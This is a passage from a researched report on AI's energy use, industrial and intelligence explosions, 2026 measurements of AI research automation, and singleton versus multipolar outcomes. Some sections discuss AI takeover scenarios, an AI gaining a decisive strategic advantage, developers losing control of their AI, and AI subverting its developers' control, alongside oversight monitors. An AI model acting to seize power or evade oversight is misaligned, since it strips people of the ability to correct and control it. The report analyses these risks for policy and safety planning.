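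Emissions should grow more slowly than electricity use. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres in 2030, and coal nearly half of the energy for Chinese AI data centres. In the European Union, renewables will meet about 70% of data centres' needs. If emissions rise by 70% while consumption doubles, each unit of electricity will produce about 15% less carbon dioxide. The IEA projected in April that data centres would cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

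AI's energy use has kept growing even as AI has become more efficient. The agency estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people are also giving AI more demanding work, such as making videos or running long agent tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request.

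AI can also save energy. In live trials at two sites, an AI system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the cooling equipment and cut its energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These savings were measured, but two sites are weak evidence about a whole economy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI have the potential to save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the energy that final users consume. That is about 3,600 TWh, more than three times what data centres will use in 2030.

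Those savings depend on companies and governments removing obstacles such as a shortage of digital skills and poor access to data. AI could also make people richer, and the agency estimates that the extra economic growth would raise energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which could cancel all the savings. In its analysis, energy policy and technology matter much more than this extra growth. On present evidence, AI is adding to an existing environmental problem and hasn't caused an abrupt change for better or worse.

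### When robots build robots

The case for a break depends on an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, which leaves out capable robots, output grows fast enough to double in about five years.

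Binder's series of articles, beginning with *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, uses government tables of what each industry buys from every other. He replaces human labour in them with robots and computing, then asks how quickly the economy's machinery could reproduce itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* explains the main limit, each sector's "payback time", which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. The economy can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential sector allows, and with current technology that sector is energy.

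Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to copy themselves would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, whereas automated research might not be enough without such machines. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for much faster growth, with output doubling every week. They describe a progression from AI directing human workers to robots that reproduce without people, and finally to machines that build things atom by atom.

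A reader of Binder's first article calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. The reader accepted that people would use less as prices rose, but gold is important in electronics. Binder doesn't regard raw materials as a hard barrier. How much a shortage matters depends largely on recycling and substitutes, as in Taagepera's model.

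A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) objected more broadly that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, because the calculation assumes that robots can replace human labour throughout industry and that factories run as intensively as they would in an emergency. It can't establish that anyone will build those robots soon, or that voters will let factories spread across the countryside.

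### Six doublings

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At present this heat hardly affects the world's temperature, and it is far less than the heat that greenhouse gases trap. An industrial explosion could make it a significant cause of warming within a few years.

World energy use is about 600 exajoules a year, an average of 19 terawatts (TW). The sun supplies about 340 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface, averaged over day and night. Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect about 30%, and the Earth absorbs the remaining 240 watts, or 122,000 TW in total. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach 1,216 TW after six years, or 1% of the sunlight absorbed.

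Comparing this heat with carbon dioxide gives an estimate of the warming it would cause. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps an extra 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the world by about 3°C. At 1,216 TW, waste heat would add 2.4 watts per square metre, so would eventually cause about 1.8°C of warming. The table's estimates rely on warming staying proportional to the heat, which is only roughly true in the last row.

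| Doublings | Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 TW | 0.02% | 0.03°C |
| 3 | 152 TW | 0.1% | 0.2°C |
| 6 | 1,216 TW | 1% | 1.8°C |
| 7 | 2,432 TW | 2% | 3.6°C |
| 8 | 4,864 TW | 4% | about 7°C |

This warming would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. After six doublings, the plausible range is about 1.5°C to 2.4°C, because it is uncertain how strongly the climate responds. The oceans would delay much of the warming for decades, so a government that waited to measure it before acting would act far too late. For comparison, data centres alone would take about 70 years to reach 1,216 TW if their power use grew 16% a year from its 2025 level.

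There are several ways to avoid this warming, but each has a cost or a limit:

- Use less energy for each product. If energy use rose by only half each time output doubled, reaching 1,216 TW would take about ten doublings instead of six. This buys time but doesn't remove the limit.
- Use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Solar panels add much less heat than nuclear or fossil power, but supplying 1,216 TW with panels that convert 20% of the light would cover an area about the size of Africa.
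- Reflect more sunlight. Sending another 0.7% of it back into space would offset the heat after six doublings, but the amount would have to double with every further doubling of energy use.
- Remove carbon dioxide. Taking out everything people have added since pre-industrial times would roughly offset the first six doublings. The seventh would use up that gain again.
- Move industry into space, where it can radiate its heat away from the Earth. This might start a race for resources there, which MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list among the major challenges that advanced AI could bring.
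- Stop growing before heat becomes a problem.

Even if the solar option stabilized the planet's temperature, humans could still lose control of ecosystems, because an Africa-sized area of panels would leave little room for many wild species.

### Grids now, limits later

If present trends continue, the pressing problem is grid connection. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts (GW). Running constantly at that capacity, they would use about 440 TWh a year, nearly as much as all data centres used in 2025.

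They would join more than 2,500 GW of projects already waiting for grid connections worldwide, including wind and solar farms and data centres, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Better equipment and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term. Grid investment, now roughly $400 billion a year, must also rise by about half by 2030, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

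The IEA recommends faster permits and better management of grid connection queues. A grid operator can also offer a data centre an earlier connection if it agrees to cut its use when electricity is scarce. Without such reforms, developers may build their own gas plants, and the agency expects 15 to 27 GW of these to power data centres by 2030. Such a plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre requires because there is no grid backup.

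A planner who expects an industrial explosion has much less reason to want faster permits, because refusing permits may be the easiest way to limit the explosion. A government could speed up approvals for power grids while setting a ceiling on total heat or land use that takes effect only if automated industry starts growing very fast. It would need to agree on the ceiling before companies and tax revenues came to depend on that growth.

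A ceiling on physical output in only one country wouldn't be enough. In Forethought's original interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable because physical output brings military power. If two rival countries started level and one stopped at three doublings while the other went on to six, the first would have an eighth of the second's output. Any limit would therefore need international inspection, though large factories and power stations are at least hard to hide.

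Control of the climate would raise the question of who decides how to use it. A single country could try to cool the world by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere, and no international body has clear authority to approve or stop it. Woolley (2021), in *Ecological Law in the Anthropocene*, finds that difficulty predicting how ecosystems respond to disturbance has always hampered environmental regulation, and that human influence on the whole Earth system makes this worse. AI might improve the predictions, but a cold country and a low-lying island could trust the same forecast and still want different temperatures. Before anyone started spraying, governments would need to decide whose consent was necessary, who would compensate farmers if rainfall shifted, and who would keep the spraying going, because stopping suddenly could bring back decades of suppressed warming within a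 few years.

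## Sorting by cause and speed

A government that wants to cap automated industry before its economy comes to depend on it needs to know how long it has. The usual measure is takeoff speed, the time AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs into three kinds:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
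- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days.

As with Sandberg's timescales, a slow takeoff would leave time to correct mistakes, while in a fast one people could rely only on preparations they had already made. In a moderate takeoff, a government could react, but mostly through existing institutions.

A takeoff's speed is separate from its start date, though people often confuse the two. A takeoff that starts in 2060 and lasts a week is late but fast. Suddenness is a third property, which describes how abruptly the pace of progress changes when AI takes over the research. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say this handover starts when 1% more AI researchers would add a tenth as much to progress as 1% more human researchers, and ends when they would add nine tenths as much. They think the handover could take from months to decades, and could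 leave AI progress twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

They also consider Bostrom's fast takeoff very unlikely now, because computing power is limited and developers need about three months to train a new leading model. Even under very aggressive assumptions, a takeoff would last months. Language models are arguably already at human level by the standards of the older discussion, and superintelligence did not follow within days. Most current disagreement therefore falls within the moderate type, which includes both a two-month takeoff and a nine-year one. Planners need a finer division, and they can get one by sorting takeoffs by cause.

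### Three loops and three explosions

Good argued that a machine able to design machines could improve on itself, but he didn't specify which part of the machine would get better. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and other techniques used to make AI. The central case is a company that automates the work of all its researchers and engineers. The main delay is the three months it takes to train a new model, although improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, take much less time.

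In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips by automating the research done at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but printing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year, judging by how fast NVIDIA's sales have grown.

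In the chip production loop, robots make more chips. They would have to mine the materials, build the factories and run them, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

The loops will probably start in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies own the records of how their staff do it. Much knowledge of chipmaking passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing it requires physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots, which have improved relatively slowly. Because the earlier loops keep running when a later one starts, the three loops produce three likely kinds of intelligence explosion:

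| Explosion | Loops running | Longest delay | Odds that the newest loop would accelerate alone | Odds that the combination accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months, to train a model | 50% | 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to print new chips | 65% | 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | All three | Years, to build factories | 80% | 90% | 10²³ times |

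The odds in the fifth column don't add up to 100% because all three explosions could happen, one after another. These odds also assume that AI has fully automated the work in question, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower than the table suggests.

Room for growth means how far effective compute could increase. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for software efficiency, so doubling the efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. The software estimate starts from an AI at the level of top humans whose training took 10²⁹ calculations. A person learns with about 10²⁴ calculations, which suggests room for a 100,000-fold improvement. Davidson and colleagues then guess that software could become another ten million times more efficient than the brain, which is much more speculative because there is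 no known example of such a learner. Chips could improve about a millionfold before reaching a physical limit on energy efficiency. Chip production could grow 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and a further billionfold using all the sun's output.

Recently, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced about one advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, software alone could produce four more such advances.

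Davidson and colleagues describe three plausible scenarios. In the gradual scenario, neither better software nor better chip design is enough to accelerate progress, which speeds up only as robots build factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then slows down until new chips and factories allow progress to take off again. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking so much that there is no noticeable pause.

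The bumpy course fits Bostrom's types badly. If superintelligence arrives during the first rush, the takeoff lasts months, but if it arrives only after the factories, the takeoff may last a decade. People living through the first year would see the same events either way.

### The condition for acceleration

A software loop can speed up or die away because two things happen at once. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Let R be all the research done so far and S the level of the software. Then:

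S = Rʳ and R' = aS

The exponent r measures the return on research. Doubling the total research done so far doubles the software level if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. R' is the research added each year, and a sets the general pace. The second equation holds once AI does all the research, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI is now doing research twice as fast, so the time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is:

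2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This is less than 1 when r is greater than 1, and progress then accelerates. The result is again the growth equation X' = gX^φ, with φ = 2 − 1/r.

Davidson and colleagues take their estimate of r from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, who put it at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose that the first doubling takes three months:

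| | r = 0.4 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 2.8 times | the same | 0.89 times | 0.61 times |
| Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | 25 years | 15 months | 12 months | 7.0 months |
| Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 4,500 years | 30 months | 19 months | 7.6 months |

The range of estimates includes a loop that nearly stops after a few doublings and one that improves software a thousandfold within eight months. This is why Davidson and colleagues give a software explosion only even odds of accelerating. At r = 0.4, better chips and ordinary growth in their number would soon matter far more than the loop. At r = 3.6, the fourth doubling would take about 20 days, much less time than it takes to train a new model. A doubling that fast would have to come from improvements made after training, unless AI found a much faster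 way to train.

Real software can improve only so far, although the equations have no upper limit. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports a March 2025 forecast by Davidson, whose model includes both the feedback and the limits. He thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years of progress in one year was possible. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, three years of progress is another thousandfold increase in effective compute. That would be an enormous change for one year, but far short of the vertical growth people often imagine when they hear "intelligence explosion".

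### Whether chips limit the software loop

The second equation assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Critics object that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a software explosion has to run on roughly the chips that already exist. If ten times as many AI researchers share the same chips, most will be waiting to run their experiments.

Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers, with no extra chips, raises research output by only 41%, so that output grows with the square root of S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r) ÷ √2 times as long as the last. With r = 1.2 this is 1.26, so progress slows. It would accelerate only if r were above 2. However, Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 refers to a doubling of cognitive input alone, so it should already include some allowance for scarce chips, though there is disagreement over how large that allowance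 should be. Applying the whole reduction to 1.2 would therefore count part of the reduction twice.

Companies' experience gives the objection some support. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as other obstacles disappear. Similarly, as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, people's ability to review that code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

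The reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a small model, a company can run twice as many experiments on small models with the same chips. Better researchers also waste less computing power, because they choose more informative experiments, find bugs before a large run starts and stop runs that are going nowhere. This reply is good for anything a company can test on a small scale, but weaker for ideas whose benefits appear only in the largest models, since those experiments won't need less computing power if the largest models keep growing.

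The objection also applies only to the software explosion. If a shortage of chips stops the software loop, the other two loops make up the shortage. The objection is therefore a reason to expect a later and more gradual explosion, but little reason to expect none.

### What companies measured in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on the share of their research that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers that share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it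 fully autonomously.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. A model rating the work of models like itself could easily be too generous, so the rise since February is more informative than the July level, provided the rater applied the same standards to both months.

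OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post with the same main title as the September one, instead estimates how often the company's agents finish researchers' tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

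None of these figures measures the speed of research. If AI did 26% of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish only 1.35 times as fast. OpenAI warns in its September post that the least automatable tasks will hold back its research in the same way. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which results to pursue.

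Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR's staff worked inside the company for more than eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

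Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways.

A plausible rival explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by large-scale trial and error to work through problems step by step. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments begun that year, responded to METR's report by pointing out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that, and the usual explanation is that OpenAI had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's speed-up came about a year later and looks much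 the same, so it may be the same improvement arriving late. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, but readers can't tell from its report which explanation is right.

The cause of faster AI progress affects the forecast. A new training method speeds up progress once, whereas AI doing research could speed it up again each time the AI improves.

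### The forecast for 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) largely accepted METR's explanation. They write for the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. They calculate that METR's figures imply AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times its past rate, five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.

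They changed their views a lot in a short time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had changed little and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, then gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer.

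They checked the new forecast in several ways. Keeping only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate gives a median date of February 2027. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These dates agree less than they appear to, because much of the evidence comes from one company and METR's report was the largest single influence. They also couldn't establish why their model had been so wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about rerunning it with the new number.

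The futurist Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. He used benchmark trends to project the length of task that AI should complete 80% of the time, then compared this with estimates from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. For 1 September 2026, the trend gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's data and 177 times his estimate from Google's. His estimates imply that AI was reliably completing real tasks only if they would take a person about ten minutes or less.

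Naam's comparison is strong evidence against taking benchmark task lengths literally, but weaker evidence against a speed-up, because a researcher can give an agent twenty tasks, discard the failures and still finish early. His data also contain almost nothing from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, and he criticises the company for not publishing more.

Even if METR and the AI Futures Project are right about the speed-up, r could still be 1 or less. Replacing people with AI speeds up research once, whatever r is, so even a loop with r = 0.4 could begin with a year of impressive progress. It would be evidence that r is greater than 1 if each equal improvement came sooner than the last while AI did nearly all the research and the number of chips hardly grew. Nobody can observe this yet because people still do much of the research and companies keep buying chips.

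### What each explosion would change

In a software explosion, power goes to whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Most of those chips and most of the leading developers are in the United States. One company could pull so far ahead that its leaders could use AI to stage a coup. Governments would have months to respond. In the example with r = 1.2, half of the doublings in the thousandfold improvement would happen within a year. A legislature that started drafting a law when the explosion began would probably finish too late, so regulators would need to already have the power to inspect a company and stop a training run.

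They would also need a way to see inside the company, since a software explosion needs no new buildings and may produce no new products until late. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes tracking, among other things, the share of research spending that goes on capital, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI subverts its developers' control. The capital share should rise as companies spend more on running AI and less on salaries. Human oversight of the research is already stretched. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

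Restricting a single model may do little to slow a software explosion. When OpenAI put security restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power that its Astra-class models used in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so total use barely changed. A regulator would therefore have to limit a company's total computing power for research, or specify how it could use the freed chips.

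An AI-technology explosion would give other countries much more influence. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea and Japan also supply essential parts of the chip industry. If the Dutch government stopped exports of ASML's machines, it could delay an AI-technology explosion until someone found a substitute, but it would have almost no effect on a software explosion already running on existing chips. Governments would also have more time, perhaps a year at first, because factories have to adopt each new technology and produce a large stock of chips. Inspectors could track equipment orders, factory changes and deliveries of new chips, which all leave records at several companies.

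A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, among the owners of mines, power stations and construction firms as well as chips. China and the Gulf states would become more important because they can expand industry quickly and have fewer rules restricting it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that authoritarian countries may have an advantage over democracies, partly because they can make their populations save more. The first stage would last years, giving governments time to negotiate limits on automated industry and its environmental impact. Inspectors could use satellites to monitor factories and power plants.

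These lists of important countries could change if secrets leak. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. A software explosion might then start in two countries, although the one with fewer chips would run it more slowly. In a full-stack explosion, a country that stole the method or model would still have to build the factories. Guarding the algorithms is therefore among the most urgent tasks for a government expecting a software explosion.

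The shortest of these response times explains why people who disagree about the odds can agree on some early work. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but concludes that the possibility of a major strategic surprise justifies preparing now. A reporting requirement for AI companies is a small burden if r is 0.4. If r is 1.2, the requirement has to be in force before the first doubling, because by the fifth, a regulator would have only about two months before the sixth.

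## Sorting by number of powers and by outcome

A regulator could know how fast AI will improve and still not know whether it will deal with one AI power or many. A singleton is a single power, human or AI, that no other can effectively oppose. In a multipolar scenario, several powers hold advanced AI and none dominates.

A "decisive strategic advantage" separates the two. This is Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take over the world. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), Koichi Takahashi sets a stricter standard, requiring an agent to have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Takahashi, who works at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, first published the paper in Japanese in 2018.

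### Four scenarios and six constraints

Takahashi describes four possible results of developing machine intelligence:

- Singleton: one superintelligence improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage.
- Multipolar: a machine could gain that advantage, but treaties, politics or competition between machines prevent it.
- Ecosystem: no machine can get that far. Many of them depend on one another, and people depend on them too heavily to switch them off, as with power grids today.
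- Upper-bound: machines designed by people stay below human level and can't operate without human instructions.

Three questions, asked in order, sort each scenario into exactly one of these types. Can machines reach human level and act on their own? If so, could one of them gain a decisive advantage? If it could, does anything stop it? People living through one of these scenarios would find it harder to tell which type it was. Takahashi says one could treat the multipolar scenario as an ecosystem of superintelligences, except that one of them might still gain a decisive advantage. People living among many well-behaved AIs wouldn't know whether that was still possible.

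He then lists six constraints that decide between the branches:

| Constraint | What it limits | Effect on the branches |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Coping with new situations without instructions | If nobody can overcome it at a realistic cost, the upper-bound scenario follows |
| Improving its own structure | Designing a better mind on the same hardware | A machine that can do this may pass human level even if engineers can't design such a mind directly |
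| Thermodynamic efficiency | Computation per unit of energy | If it binds, machines stall before a decisive advantage, which favours an ecosystem |
| Updating physical infrastructure | The speed of developing new hardware, since experiments take time | A machine that overcomes it can multiply an early lead |
| Relative advantage | How much better prediction helps against rivals | If it binds, a slightly better machine can't dominate, which favours an ecosystem |
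| Locality | How fast a machine spread over a large area can respond | If it binds, taking over more computers brings less and less advantage |

A singleton has to break or avoid all of them. It could do so by taking control of most of the world's computing power or by rebuilding its own hardware. Which outcome occurs, singleton or multipolar, may then depend on whether designers can limit a machine's tendency to acquire resources.

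The thermodynamic constraint gives little reason to expect machines to stay below human level. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and Takahashi uses this to estimate a minimum of very roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules for a typical calculation. He estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules each. On these estimates, a machine could be about a thousand times as efficient as the brain before reaching the limit. The limit matters more for machines far above human level, which would need a great deal of energy unless they used reversible computing, which avoids erasing information.

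The most important constraint on the number of powers is how far one machine is ahead of its rivals. Many planning problems get exponentially harder as they get bigger. If searching one move further ahead takes ten times as much computing, a machine with twice its rival's computing power can search less than a third of a move further, and one with a thousand times as much can search three moves further. Takahashi concludes that a machine would need to be ahead by orders of magnitude to be sure of defeating its rivals.

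Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so a mind spread across the planet can't react as a whole any faster than that. It could station copies of itself in different places, but the copies would have to agree on what to do.

These last two constraints protect machines from one another much better than they protect people from machines. Takahashi's argument about prediction assumes that the rivals control similar amounts of matter and energy, and a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters against a government that takes days to respond.

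### The upper-bound scenario in 2026

Takahashi suggests measuring a machine's autonomy by how long it can act without human direction. OpenAI's agents already complete some research tasks on their own that would take a person hours, and AI can prove hard theorems. Takahashi's version of the upper-bound scenario, in which machines are inherently below human level, is therefore already wrong for much intellectual work.

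A weaker version is plausible, since people still supervise the research that AI does. AI may continue to surpass people at some tasks while remaining worse at others that every large project needs. That would make it hard for an AI to become a singleton by itself, but a group of people using AI could still become one, because they could do the tasks that AI did poorly.

### Whether a small lead becomes decisive

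*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the argument that even a small lead could be decisive. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The leader could use the better AI to invent weapons, or to build robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Past a certain point, it could keep its lead indefinitely.

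The value of a few months' lead depends on the pace of AI progress. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, a six-month lead is a threefold lead in effective compute, or about a sixth of the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If automated AI research fit three years of progress into one, the same lead would be half of such an advance. If it fit ten years into one, the lead would be 1.7 such advances. These figures assume that the follower stays six months behind. If the follower also automates its research, or copies the leader's, the gap in months may shrink as fast as the pace rises.

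Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step will be decisive. Suppose one numbers the levels of AI ability. An actor at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. They give several reasons to expect rivals to stay close:

- Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a follower can train its model on the outputs of the leader's.
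- State spies can steal models. On a five-level scale of security, AI companies are at about level two or three, and only the top level would stop the best-resourced attackers.
- A country that expects to be dominated can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.
- Rushing through an intelligence explosion makes it more likely that the leader will lose control of its own AI, in which case nobody has won except perhaps the AI.

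A decisive military advantage is even harder to gain over a nuclear power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it requires undermining that power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. If other states see early that a project will achieve this, they can intervene before it does. A country with a small lead therefore has a reason to hide it, and its rivals have a reason to attack on weak evidence.

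Daniel Kokotajlo's change of mind is a reason for caution on both sides. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued from historical cases that a leader could win even if AI developed gradually. Within months he decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. He repaired the argument and revised his overall view in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

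Takahashi allows one exception to his rule that a slight lead is not enough. He assumes that technology spreads and temporary imbalances even out, but this takes time. If an agent gets ahead by luck and makes its position permanent before then, he calls the result a "frozen accident".

### Winning by growth

A country might dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets larger, according to this equation:

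Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k sets the pace. If a country starts with 60% of world output and initially grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world initially grows at 4%, its share rises to 69% after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 93% after sixteen. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, its share would have stayed at 60%.

Because the countries left behind can form a trading bloc, a leading country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. It could plausibly pass half if it led on AI, and together with its allies it already has more than half.

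The spread of technology is a more serious obstacle. Other countries can copy what the leader has to discover, and American companies would want to sell their AI to German factories that already have the machines and workers. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A coalition might do this by extending today's export controls on chips, or a small group might do it after a coup.

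RAND, an American policy research organisation, has modelled when such a lead fades and when it feeds on itself. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, follows two economies and the gaps between them in AI technology, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. Using AI widely provides experience that improves the technology, and better technology makes it easier to use AI widely. When hardware isn't scarce and each gap would fade if left alone, the lead nevertheless grows if:

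βρ > λ₁λ₂

β is how strongly a lead in use feeds the lead in technology, and ρ is how strongly technology feeds use. λ₁ and λ₂ are the yearly rates at which the two leads fade. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1 and both leads fade at 0.25, so 0.005 is far below 0.0625 and the follower catches up. In his "development flywheel", the feedbacks are both 0.9 and the leads fade at 0.2. Here 0.81 is far above 0.04, and the leader pulls away without any intelligence explosion.

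He ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. These are the results after 20 years when investment adjusts quickly:

| Length of head start | Economies converge | Gap grows but stays under 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start makes the eventual gap larger but hardly changes whether the economies converge, which depends on the feedbacks. The percentages mean little as forecasts, because nobody has measured β and ρ for AGI and Sytsma drew both evenly between 0 and 1. Their product then averages 0.25, four times the fading term in the scaling-wall example, so the high share of runs that diverge comes largely from the chosen ranges. His finding that a follower gains most by acting early is more useful, especially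 against a flywheel. An intelligence explosion is generally hard to counter once it has started.

### RAND's eight futures

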